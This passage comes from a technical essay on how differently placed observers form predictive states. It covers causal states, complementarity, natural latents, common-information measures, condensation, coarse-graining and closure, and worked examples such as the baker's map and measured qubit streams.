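Adding a third sensor to the two-bit world helps to separate three claims that the word "incompatible" can run together. The new sensor reports z = x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It flips when exactly one of the bits flips, which has probability

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34.

This probability is the same whatever happened before, so the z-readings form a two-state Markov chain. Like the x-agent and the y-agent, the z-agent has two causal states and a statistical complexity of 1 bit. Its entropy rate is 0.92 bits.

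No single reading determines either of the other two. If x is 0, for example, z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any two readings determine the third, because y = x XOR z and x = y XOR z. The z-agent has no evidence in its own readings that z is a compound of two other bits. An observer of all three could distinguish z from x and y, though, because x and y flip independently, while z flips 70% of the time when x flips and 30% when it doesn't.

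Every pair of these sensors has incomparable partitions, but this applies to single readings, and longer records can remove the incompatibility. For example, the level and direction of the four-phase tide also have incomparable partitions, but their full records are compatible because each record identifies the phase.

The x, y and z records are also complementary in pairs, because no two of the full records settle the same non-trivial question. Since the two-bit world involves chance, the sets in the definition have to be sets of complete histories instead of sets of microstates.

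Complementary records can still be correlated. When z flips, there is a 79% chance that y has flipped, so the z-agent could guess well when y changes if it knew how the two-bit world worked. But it could never learn whether y is 0 or 1. Reversing both bits throughout a history changes every y-reading but no z-reading, so the two values of y remain equally likely however long the z-record is.

Two descriptions contradict each other if they give different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence. The descriptions from the three sensors never do this. Suppose x and z are both 0. The z-agent gives a probability of 0.66 that z will be 0 at the next step. An x-agent that knew how the world worked would give 0.5, the average of the 0.66 it would give if it knew z was 0 and the 0.34 it would give if it knew z was 1. The two agents' probabilities differ only because they have different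 evidence.

Beim Graben and Atmanspacher establish that classical records can be complementary. But correct classical descriptions still can't contradict each other, because the probabilities for every sensor come from a single distribution over microstates or histories.

### Whether pooling removes the incompatibility

The main objection to the comparison with quantum mechanics is that an observer of a classical system can, in principle, read two sensors at once without disturbing anything. *Bohr's complementarity* (2026) explains that two quantities are incompatible in quantum theory if no joint measurement reproduces the statistics of both for every way of preparing the system. The pooled sensor in the two-bit world is such a joint measurement, so x, y and z are compatible by this standard. The two cuts of the square are also compatible, since an observer who reads both sensors knows which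 quarter the point is in.

Measuring the quantities one after the other doesn't get around the quantum restriction either. According to *No Information Without Disturbance* (2007), for some pairs of quantities, measuring one destroys all information about the previous value of the other.

The reply is that an agent confined to one sensor can't combine its readings with those from another. The x-agent has no more access to the value of y than it would if physics forbade the measurement. A classical world could even impose this restriction on everyone. *No Return to Classical Reality* (2015) describes an entirely classical toy system in which measurements have limited sharpness and disturb the state. The system's three measurements show a form of complementarity. The two-bit world would behave similarly if reading either bit reset the other at random, because no sequence of readings would then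 reveal both bits at the same moment.

The reply is right about what a confined agent can know, but it makes the incompatibility depend on the agent's equipment. In the original two-bit world, a second sensor would remove the incompatibility and also let the agent work out what the other agents observe. The x-agent can't discover that its description is complementary to the y-agent's, because that takes readings from both. Anyone who can make that comparison already has a description in which x and y are both definite, which no better sensor could provide in quantum mechanics.

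### Whether agency is relative too

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act by trial and reward. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about what to count.

Abel and colleagues use four conditions for agency, taken largely from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice. A person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether a causal model contains a source of action can depend on which variables the modeler includes. Any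 behavior fits some goal, so an observer needs a further principle to rule out trivial ones, such as a broken thermostat's goal of always setting a room to 20°. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that it is also relative to these choices.

As with predictive states, the question has no answer until somebody makes a choice. The choice of boundary is the most closely connected to predictive states, because deciding where an agent ends also decides what counts as its input, and a different stream of inputs can have different causal states. The other commitments are not choices of sensor or partition, so two observers with identical readings can still disagree about which goals are meaningful, and pooling their sensors would not settle the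 disagreement.

This view also has no counterpart yet to the theorems about causal states. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames, and a proof, to later work. They call the commitments arbitrary but leave open how to choose among frames, suggesting that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. Their examples make a good case that some systems are agents in one frame and not in another, but they don't show that the answer varies for every system. A bird in flight, for example, may meet all four conditions in any frame a biologist would seriously propose.

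## The view that some states are shared by every adequate observer

A third view holds that some variables can be recovered from the model of every observer who meets a few conditions, whatever else the model contains. It builds on cases like temperature, on which very different observers agree. If two people measure different liters of the same still air with different instruments, they get the same temperature. Temperature is also useful in almost every physical system, and Shalizi and Moore could not explain why.

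Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give this view its most precise form in *Natural Latents*. They begin with the fact that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet people do share concepts. Infants learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a short list of things a word could mean. Wentworth and Lorell also point to signs that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. They ask what would guarantee that one agent's concepts translate into another's. Levine (2026) asks the same question in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians: whether the internal variables of two models that predict identically must be translatable, or whether an alien mind could have concepts that ours cannot express.

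### Two agents who predict alike

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings from two regions of a gas. They give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. Their models also contain latent variables, or latents, which neither agent observes directly, and Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's.

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other given Λ:

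P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two rolls. The first roll is evidence about the second only because it is evidence about the bias.

A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂. If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle, the bicycle's color is at least approximately redundant, because either patch reveals it. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

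Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate, since people who build such models usually want the latents to explain how the observables are related. This assumption excludes models that could predict just as well, such as one that links X₁ directly to X₂ and has no latents.

### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable R. The proof for two observables starts with a fixed value of Λ. Given that value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both of these equal R. If R equals r with probability p, then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal r with probability p. Because they are independent, that probability is also p². So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

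The theorem survives small errors. For any Λ and R,

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂),

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that two variables carry about each other. The first term on the right measures how far Λ falls short of mediating, and the other two measure how far R falls short of being redundant. If all three are small, Λ nearly determines R.

Suppose that Alice's latent is natural. Because it is redundant, any mediator Bob chooses as his latent determines it. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

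Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, because X₁ trivially mediates: once its value is fixed, it can't vary with X₂. He can equally use X₂. If Alice's latent is to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone must determine it and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. In the approximate version, if Alice wants at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent to remain whatever mediator Bob uses, her latent must be redundant to within ε bits.

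If Levine's question is about every internal variable, the answer is therefore no. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 1% of the time. Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂. They make identical predictions, and both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂, but neither latent determines the other. Levine calls natural latents a first answer because they identify the variables that must translate.

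Causal states don't generally qualify. Take an agent's past readings as X₁ and its future readings as X₂. The causal state mediates between them, and the past determines it. It is a natural latent only if the future determines it as well. Since

Cμ − E = H[causal state | future],

this happens exactly when the statistical complexity equals the excess entropy. A signal with period 8 passes the test, but the x-agent in the two-bit world fails it, because Cμ is 1 bit and E is only 0.53. Its next reading mediates between past and future just as well as its latest one does, yet the two agree only 90% of the time. Shalizi and Crutchfield's refinement lemma still guarantees that every equally good summary of the past determines the causal state. It says nothing about an agent whose latents are not functions of the past.

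### Coin flips and gases

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for roughly 6% of coins it isn't enough to tell which side the other batch favored.

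The theorem's bound is twice the larger redundancy error, so the uncertainty that remains about the median when the bias is known is at most about 0.12 bits. Adding the two errors instead gives a bound of 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median itself is not a good natural latent, because it mediates badly. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain when the median is known. Carol could instead record which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the first batch's share of heads. Only about 1 bit of mutual information then remains, but the second batch leaves more than 0.4 bits of uncertainty about her record. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, because they make it easier to agree on any fixed rounding but also reveal finer details that the two batches share and the rounding omits.

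An ideal gas at equilibrium in a closed container has the same structure. Suppose it is divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but hold a great many molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about that of a distant one. Temperature therefore approximately mediates between distant chunks, and Wentworth and Lorell expect it to be an approximate natural latent.

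They give this example as an intuition and don't calculate its errors. As with the coin, the size of the errors would depend on how finely an observer records the temperature. Still, the argument assumes very little about the molecules, which makes it a promising start on Shalizi and Moore's puzzle. It explains why observers of different parts of one gas should agree, but leaves open why the shared variable should be temperature in so many different materials.

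### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as independence given a deterministic constraint. A constant trivially meets the first requirement, and meets the second if X₁ and X₂ are already independent, so the interesting cases are those where the shared value varies.

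Information theorists had studied the first requirement long before. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much two variables have in common if each must be able to produce the common part alone. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, write their measure as

K(X₁; X₂) = max H(W), where W = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The common part of two observers' partitions is the finest partition that both partitions refine or equal. For example, suppose two perception systems label the same road users at an intersection, and one uses "car" where the other distinguishes sedans from SUVs. The finest labeling that both systems can work out, each from its own output, is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person.

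W can be found from a table of the joint probabilities, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. Non-zero entries in the same row share a value of X₁, so they must share a value of W, and the same goes for columns. W is therefore constant across any set of non-zero entries connected by moves along rows and columns. If all the non-zero entries are connected, W has only one value and K is zero. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves that the amount of common randomness two observers can extract per sample is then still zero over long runs of independent samples, even if they tolerate a vanishing amount of error.

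Most tables have no separate blocks, because a little noise makes every combination possible. The bit and its copy with 1% errors have 0.92 bits of mutual information, but K is zero. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that K is discontinuous. In this example, K is 1 bit if the copy has no errors, but zero for any error rate strictly between 0 and 100%. For pairs of Gaussian variables, K is zero however strong their correlation, unless one is an exact linear function of the other.

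The second requirement, mediation, corresponds to a measure that Aaron Wyner proposed in 1975. Wyner's common information C is the least information that a mediator must carry about the two observables together. Karakasis and Saad give the ordering

K ≤ I ≤ C,

where I is the mutual information. For the noisy copy, the three values are 0, 0.92 and 0.99 bits. As *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out, an exact natural latent has to satisfy Wyner's constraint and Gács and Körner's at once. This is possible only when all three quantities are equal, which means that the table splits into blocks and the observables are independent inside each block. Hence exact natural latents are rare, and useful ones are usually approximate.

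### Agents with different sensors

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables they share. The x-agent and the y-agent share no observables. Agents that do share observables may agree only roughly on their probabilities, and a contributor to an online discussion of *Natural Latents* notes that the theorem tolerates some error, but not in this assumption.

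The definition of a natural latent still applies to such agents. If the x-agent's record is the first observable and the y-agent's record is the second, a redundant variable is one that each agent can determine from its own record. In the two-bit world, the records are independent, so any variable that both agents could determine would have to be independent of itself, and only a constant is.

Correlation between the records is not enough to change this. The x-record and the record of the third sensor, z = x XOR y, gain about 0.04 bits of mutual information per step, or about 44 bits over 1,000 steps. But any finite x-record can occur together with any z-record of the same length, so the table has a single block, and there is no variable that both the x-agent and the z-agent can read.

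We can add a third bit, s, which flips on average once in a million steps and never affects x or y. It could stand for a season in a world where x and y change by the minute. In the first case, both sensors report s exactly, so one agent observes (x, s) and the other observes (y, s). Each agent has four equally likely causal states, so its statistical complexity is 2 bits, one of which is the value of s. Since x and y are independent given s, s is an exact natural latent. Neither agent's partition of the microstates is finer than the other's, but both refine the partition into s = 0 and s = 1.

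Next, suppose that each agent's reading of s is wrong 20% of the time, with independent errors. A single reading leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about s, so one pair of readings has no good natural latent. But s rarely changes, so an agent can collect 25 readings and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong about 0.04% of the time and leaves about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about s. So s is very nearly redundant across two batches of 25 readings and very nearly mediates between them.

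| What the two agents compare | K (Gács–Körner) | Mutual information | C (Wyner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading each of x and y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with s reported exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with 20% errors in s | 0 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 25 readings each, with 20% errors in s | 0 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

All values are in bits. In the last row, K is still zero because an unlucky run of errors could make any two batches occur together. The agents still share s for practical purposes, which the approximate theorem captures but K does not. Carol's coin was harder because its bias could have any value, including values too close together for a batch to distinguish. The two values of s are far apart, so more readings reduce the redundancy error without uncovering finer shared details.

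Because s changes slowly, each agent can accumulate evidence about the same value, which is not possible with Gács and Körner's independent samples. Each agent also has a reason to keep s in its predictive state. If s were a fresh coin toss at every step and both sensors reported it exactly, it would be common to both records, but neither agent's causal state would include it, because it would not help to predict anything. Wentworth and Lorell give a more general version of the slow case. If one component of a Markov chain is almost certain to be conserved over some period while the rest is thoroughly mixed, that component should be an approximate natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period.

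Agents can share a variable in this sense without knowing that they share it. The (x, s)-agent reads two bits and can't tell from its own record that s is the one another agent also sees. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should use words for natural latents, but they acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Adding agents can also shrink what they all have in common. Let u, v and t be independent fair bits, and let one agent observe u and v, another v and t, and a third t and u. Each pair of agents shares exactly one bit, but all three share only a constant. A state common to two agents may therefore not be common to all of them. As the group grows, K cannot increase and C cannot decrease. In this example, C rises from 1 bit for each pair to 3 bits for all three agents.

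### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles cases like this one because it allows different groups of observables to share different variables. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of the theory, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. If notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explain differential equations, a clerk who needs both notebooks fetches the same explanation twice. Moving that explanation to a separate notebook tagged with both subjects avoids this duplication.

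In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents, each tagged with the observables it helps to determine. The score of a set of observables is the total entropy of all latents tagged with at least one of them, where each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents that have all of its tags plus at least one other. This score is never lower than the joint entropy of the observables in the set. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that joint entropy for every set.

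The latents u, v and t, each tagged with the two agents who observe it, form a perfect condensation for the three agents. Describing the first agent's observations takes 2 bits, and describing those of any two agents together takes 3, which equals their joint entropy. No single latent could do this, because any variable that all three agents can read is constant.

According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), a condensation is perfect only if it meets a redundancy condition, that each latent can be determined from any one of the observables it is tagged with. Eisenstat proved that, given two perfect condensations of the same observables, any latent in one together with all the latents above it determines the matching bundle in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special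 case, in which one latent contributes to all the observables and each observable has a private remainder.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Demski notes that sometimes even an approximate version doesn't exist, and attributes this to the fact that interaction information, a measure of how three or more variables depend on one another, can be negative. Single readings of x, y and z = x XOR y illustrate the problem. Any two readings are independent, so a latent that could be read off from both would be constant. Each reading could then have only a private latent, and these latents would have to be independent of one another. But the three readings are not independent, because any two determine the third.

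For imperfect cases, Eisenstat proved a more general objectivity theorem, which limits how far two condensations can differ. The follow-up essay *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which that limit should be tight enough to match their latents one to one, but does not give the proofs. One example has many dice with unknown biases, and each observation includes the sum of the rolls of two of them. If every die contributes to enough observations, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones, different agents should find the biases as latents.

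Different agents' latents match less closely for a random walk, in which a number goes up or down at random at each step. An agent can describe the walk by recording its position at a midpoint, then at a midpoint of each half, and so on. Another agent that chooses different cut points gets different latents, but a few of one agent's latents together nearly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether a theorem could cover both this case and the Ising model of a magnet near its critical temperature, where patterns of every size occur.

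Eisenstat and Wentworth interpret such results differently. Demski reports that Eisenstat prefers to speak of commonalities between agents and finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since under its conditions there is a correct set of latents, apart from relabeling.

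Both theories, however, take a set of observables as given. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Demski prefers to treat condensation's observables as questions that interest the agent, because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Shalizi and Moore's observer also had to choose a set of observables. Agents may be forced to the same answers if they start from the same questions, but neither theory requires them to do so.

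## Does a coarser sensor give a simpler state?

Merging readings can leave an agent with less to predict and less to remember. In the two-bit world, replacing the pooled sensor with the x-sensor cuts the statistical complexity from 2 bits to 1. Shalizi and Moore give an example with a much larger reduction, a cubic centimeter of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure. An agent would have to store the whole microstate, about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, to predict the molecules, but needs only 33.3 bits if it reads just the internal energy once a millisecond.

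However, a coarser sensor does not always give a simpler state. It can also leave the predictive state unchanged, or replace a two-state memory with an infinite one. An example can test Shalizi and Moore's claim that the causal states of a coarse sensor "cannot be any finer" than those of a suitable fine sensor.

### When a coarse level predicts itself

Suppose that a fine sensor's readings form a Markov chain and that a coarse sensor groups those readings into cells. The grouping is lumpable if the cells again form a Markov chain. The usual test needs only the transition probabilities. For any two fine readings i and j in the same cell, and for every cell B,

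Σ P(i → k) = Σ P(j → k),

where both sums run over the fine readings k in B. In words, readings that share a cell must have the same chance of moving to each cell.

The x-sensor passes this test, because 00 and 01 both move to x = 1 with probability 0.1. A sensor that reports x AND y fails it, because it groups 00, 01 and 10, which move to 11 with different probabilities (0.03, 0.07 and 0.27). Failure is the normal case. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Software in the natural world* that most groupings destroy the Markov property.

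The test is for strong lumpability, which means that the cells form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. A grouping is weakly lumpable if the cells form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

A coarse level can also predict itself without being a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues call a coarse sensor informationally closed if the fine record adds nothing to the coarse record for predicting coarse readings:

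I(fine past; coarse future | coarse past) = 0.

They compare such a level to software. The result of adding two numbers on a computer doesn't depend on the details of the transistors that hold them, so a programmer can predict it without examining the hardware. They prove that informational closure is equivalent to what they call causal closure, which means that the coarse past preserves every distinction in the fine past that matters for the coarse future. One of their examples is the Hopfield network, a model of memory in which simple units settle into stored patterns. The similarities between the network's present activity and each stored pattern form a closed level, so an observer can predict how the network retrieves a memory without tracking individual units.

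Computational closure holds when the fine causal state determines the coarse one. For a sensor that coarse-grains each reading separately, informational closure implies computational closure, but computational closure does not guarantee informational closure.

Under computational closure, the fine causal state determines the coarse one, so each coarse state is a group of fine states. Grouping never raises entropy, so the coarser sensor never needs more memory, though it may need just as much. The tide gauge merges four phases into two readings, but its past readings reveal the phase, so it has the same four causal states as a sensor that reports the phase directly. The gauge is informationally closed even though its readings are not a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues use the same four-state cycle to show that closure doesn't require lumpability.

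### Coin flips in a square

The baker's map is a deterministic rule that moves the points of a square much as a baker works dough. It stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. If u is the horizontal position and v the vertical position, both between 0 and 1, then

(u, v) → (2u, v/2) if u is below 1/2, and
(u, v) → (2u − 1, (v + 1)/2) otherwise.

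The rule is simpler when u and v are written in binary, as u = 0.s₀s₁s₂… and v = 0.s₋₁s₋₂…. Each step moves the first digit of u to the front of v. A point therefore encodes a sequence of digits that is infinite in both directions, and the map shifts the sequence by one place. If all points are equally likely, the digits behave like fair coin flips. The digit s₀ is the latest flip, the digits of v are the earlier ones, and the remaining digits of u are the flips to come.

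Sensor Q reports which quarter of the square the point is in. The left or right half gives the latest flip, and the bottom or top half gives the flip before it, so Q reports the last two flips. After 01 or 11, the next reading is 10 or 11 with equal probability, and after 00 or 10, it is 00 or 01 with equal probability. Only the latest flip matters for the forecast, so Q has two causal states, a statistical complexity of 1 bit and an entropy rate of 1 bit.

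Sensor F reports only left or right, which is the result of the latest flip. Its readings are fair coin tosses, so it has one causal state and a complexity of zero. The grouping is strongly lumpable, because the chance of being in the right half next is 1/2 from every quarter. F is also informationally closed, but only because even Q's record gives no information about F's future readings. Rosas and colleagues note that pure noise can pass the test for closure this way, and they treat such a level as equivalent to a sensor with one constant reading.

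A sensor that reports only top or bottom gives the older of the two flips. Its readings are also fair coin tosses, so they have one causal state. But an agent that reads Q can predict the next top–bottom reading with certainty, because it will be the newer of the two current flips. The top–bottom sensor is therefore not informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues use this chain, with numbered states in place of quarters, as their example of computational closure without informational closure. The grouping is only weakly lumpable, because the next reading is certain instead of random if the point starts in a known quarter.

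### A coarse sensor with infinitely many states

Sensor G reports 1 if the last two flips were both 1, meaning that the point is in the top right quarter, and 0 otherwise. Like F, it merges Q's four readings into two.

Let p be the probability, given G's readings so far, that the latest flip was 1. The next reading is 1 only if the latest flip was 1 and the new flip is 1 too, which has probability p/2. After a reading of 1, the latest flip was certainly 1, so p = 1. After a reading of 0, Bayes' rule gives the new value

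p′ = [(1 − p)/2] / [1 − p/2] = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

The numerator is the chance that the latest flip was 0 and the new one is 1, since this is the only way a new flip of 1 can give a reading of 0. The denominator is the total chance of a reading of 0.

Starting from p = 1, successive 0s take p through 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/5, 3/8 and so on. The chance that the next reading is 1 is half of each value:

| 0-readings since the last 1 (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
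|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next reading is 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 3/16 |
| Long-run probability of the state | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 5/64 | 1/16 |

The chances alternate above and below 0.191 as they approach it, and they never repeat. Each value of n therefore gives a different forecast and is a separate causal state, so G has infinitely many.

The long-run probabilities come from the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. After a 1, there are 2ⁿ equally likely runs of n flips, and Fib(n + 1) of them produce only 0-readings. Since a quarter of all readings are 1s, state n has probability

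π(n) = Fib(n + 1) / 2ⁿ⁺².

This gives a statistical complexity of 3.59 bits and an entropy rate of 0.70 bits per step. The same entropy rate follows from the gaps between 1s. They are independent, last 4 steps on average and have an entropy of 2.80 bits each, which gives 2.80/4 = 0.70 bits per step.

| Sensor | What it reports | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Uncertainty about its next reading given Q's past (bits) |
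|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | last two flips | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | latest flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top–bottom | flip before the latest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G | whether both were 1 | infinitely many | 3.59 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

F and G are both coarser than Q and have two readings each, but F needs less memory than Q and G needs more. G's readings are also a poor return on that memory, since the past carries only 0.15 bits of information about the future. An agent that reads Q and wants to predict only G's readings needs 1 bit, the latest flip, and predicts them better than G's own agent can. (F's agent could also work out G's readings from its own last two, although its causal state keeps neither of them.)

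G's agent needs infinite memory only to predict perfectly. If it counts 0s only up to three and treats all longer runs alike, it has four states with an entropy of 1.75 bits, half the full amount, and its uncertainty about the next reading rises by only about 0.0003 bits. The memory it needs also depends on the time between readings. If it takes a reading only at every second step, successive readings share no flips, so it needs no memory.

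### Why ambiguous readings multiply the states

Q's agent always knows the latest flip, because each reading includes it. G's agent often doesn't, because after a flip of 0 the next reading is 0 whether the new flip is 0 or 1. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield (2023), in *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes*, call a model unifilar if its current hidden state and the next reading always determine its next hidden state. When a model is not unifilar, an observer can lose track of the hidden state even after knowing it exactly.

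The observer then has to keep track of a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the readings so far. For G, the belief state is the number p. Two hidden states allow infinitely many distributions, and each new reading can lead the observer to one it has never held before. A system with two hidden states can therefore produce a process with infinitely many causal states. This also happened when Crutchfield and Shalizi raised the threshold on the logistic map.

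An agent can number G's belief states 0, 1, 2 and so on, because every reading of 1 restores certainty and restarts the count. If no reading ever restores certainty, different histories usually lead to different beliefs, and there can be uncountably many beliefs.

Ambiguity doesn't always have this effect. The top–bottom sensor never reveals the latest flip, but its agent's belief about it stays at one half forever, so one causal state is enough.

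### Whether coarse states can be finer

Shalizi and Moore's remark concerns a fine sensor whose readings are already its own causal states, like the pooled sensor in the two-bit world. Taken literally, it is correct, since a coarser sensor's causal states never strictly refine those of the finer one.

The coarse causal states cannot strictly refine the fine ones. Both can be treated as partitions of the fine sensor's histories, because each fine history determines a coarse one. If the coarse states did strictly refine the fine ones, some two fine histories, h and h′, would share a fine state but belong to different coarse states. All the histories that produce the same coarse readings as h are in h's coarse state and so, by the assumption, in h's fine state. They therefore all give the same forecast of future coarse readings as h does, which is the forecast the coarse agent makes. The same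 holds for h′. But h and h′ share a fine state, so their forecasts are equal and they must belong to the same coarse state, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof allows the two partitions to be incomparable, meaning that neither is finer than the other. This is the case for Q and G, even though Q's partition has two cells and G's has infinitely many. G's state n = 2 contains some histories that end in a flip of 0 and some that end in a flip of 1, which belong to different causal states for Q. Histories that end in 0 form a single causal state for Q, but they are spread over all of G's states except n = 0.

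Q's four readings reduce to two causal states, so Q is not quite the kind of sensor Shalizi and Moore describe. The pooled sensor meets their condition exactly and has four causal states. The AND sensor is coarser than the pooled sensor but has infinitely many. Right after a 1, the AND sensor's next reading is 1 with probability 0.63. After one, two and three 0s, the probability is 0.21, 0.18 and 0.16, and it keeps falling, because a longer run of 0s makes it more likely that the slow bit x is 0. In a similar example from Rosas and colleagues, a three-state chain has two causal states but acquires infinitely many when an observer merges two of the chain's states.

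Shalizi and Moore add that an observer may not need to go "all the way back to the original partition" to find the coarse causal states. This suggests that the coarse states lie between the coarse readings and the fine ones. The AND sensor's states don't lie there, because each is a belief built up from a run of readings rather than a pooled group of them. The dynamics still determines the states for each sensor, as Shalizi and Moore's main argument requires, but it doesn't arrange them as levels in a single hierarchy.

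They partly allow for this, saying that causal states from different starting observables only sometimes form a hierarchy of emergence. They also report that Crutchfield uses "submergence" for a coarse description that is less efficient than the finer one. G is an extreme case, because about 4% of what its agent stores helps to predict its future, compared with all of the 1 bit that Q's agent stores.

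Compatibility, in beim Graben and Atmanspacher's sense, doesn't predict which coarse sensors give simpler states. Q and F are compatible because both are generating. G is not generating, since its record doesn't show an isolated flip of 1, so Q and G are incompatible. The pooled sensor and the x-sensor are also incompatible, but in that pair the coarser sensor has the simpler state.

Q's causal state meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for an exact natural latent between Q's past and future, because the latest flip also appears in the next reading. Both the past and the future therefore determine the state. With the coarser sensor, the past still determines G's causal state, but the future reveals only 0.15 of its 3.59 bits.

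### Measuring a stream of qubits

Quantum measurement makes ambiguous readings almost unavoidable. A qubit is the simplest quantum system, and a standard measurement of it has two possible outcomes. The experimenter chooses a measurement basis, which for present purposes is an angle θ between 0 and π. If the qubit's own state has angle α, outcome 0 has probability

cos²((θ − α)/2).

Venegas-Li and Crutchfield study sources that emit a series of qubits, controlled by a finite hidden Markov chain. The experimenter measures every qubit in the same basis, which gives an ordinary sequence of 0s and 1s. One of their sources emits each qubit at angle 0 or π/2, and never two at angle 0 in a row. No measurement can always tell the two apart. If the source emitted perfectly distinguishable qubits instead, and the experimenter used the matching basis, the outcomes would have just two causal states,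 a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits and an entropy rate of 0.667 bits.

For the source with angles 0 and π/2, the number of causal states depends on the measurement angle:

| Measurement angle θ | Relation to the emitted qubits | Causal states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or π | aligned with the qubits at angle 0 | infinitely many, countable |
| π/4 | halfway between the two kinds | one |
| π/2 | aligned with the qubits at angle π/2 | infinitely many, countable |
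| any other angle | not aligned with either kind | uncountably many |

At θ = π/2, outcome 1 can come only from a qubit at angle 0. The next qubit must then be at angle π/2, so the chance of another 1 is zero. As 0s follow, the chance of a 1 becomes 1/4, 1/6, 1/5, 3/16 and so on, which is G's sequence without its first term. The entropy rate is 0.599 bits. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield estimate the statistical complexity at 3.69 bits by cutting off the list of states. Summing over all the states gives 3.71 bits.

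At θ = π/4, both kinds of qubit give outcome 0 with probability 0.85. The record is therefore a sequence of biased coin tosses and contains no information about the order of the qubits. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield prove that a measurement basis with this effect exists for every source that emits two distinct kinds of qubit.

At the remaining angles the statistical complexity is infinite. The statistical complexity dimension measures how fast the memory grows, as the number of extra bits the agent needs each time it doubles the precision of its belief state. For a different source, with three hidden states, the dimension is 1.38 and the entropy rate is 0.89 bits. For the source in the table, the dimension falls smoothly to zero as θ approaches 0, π/2 or π. At π/4 it drops to zero abruptly, so any error in setting that angle replaces the single causal state with uncountably many.

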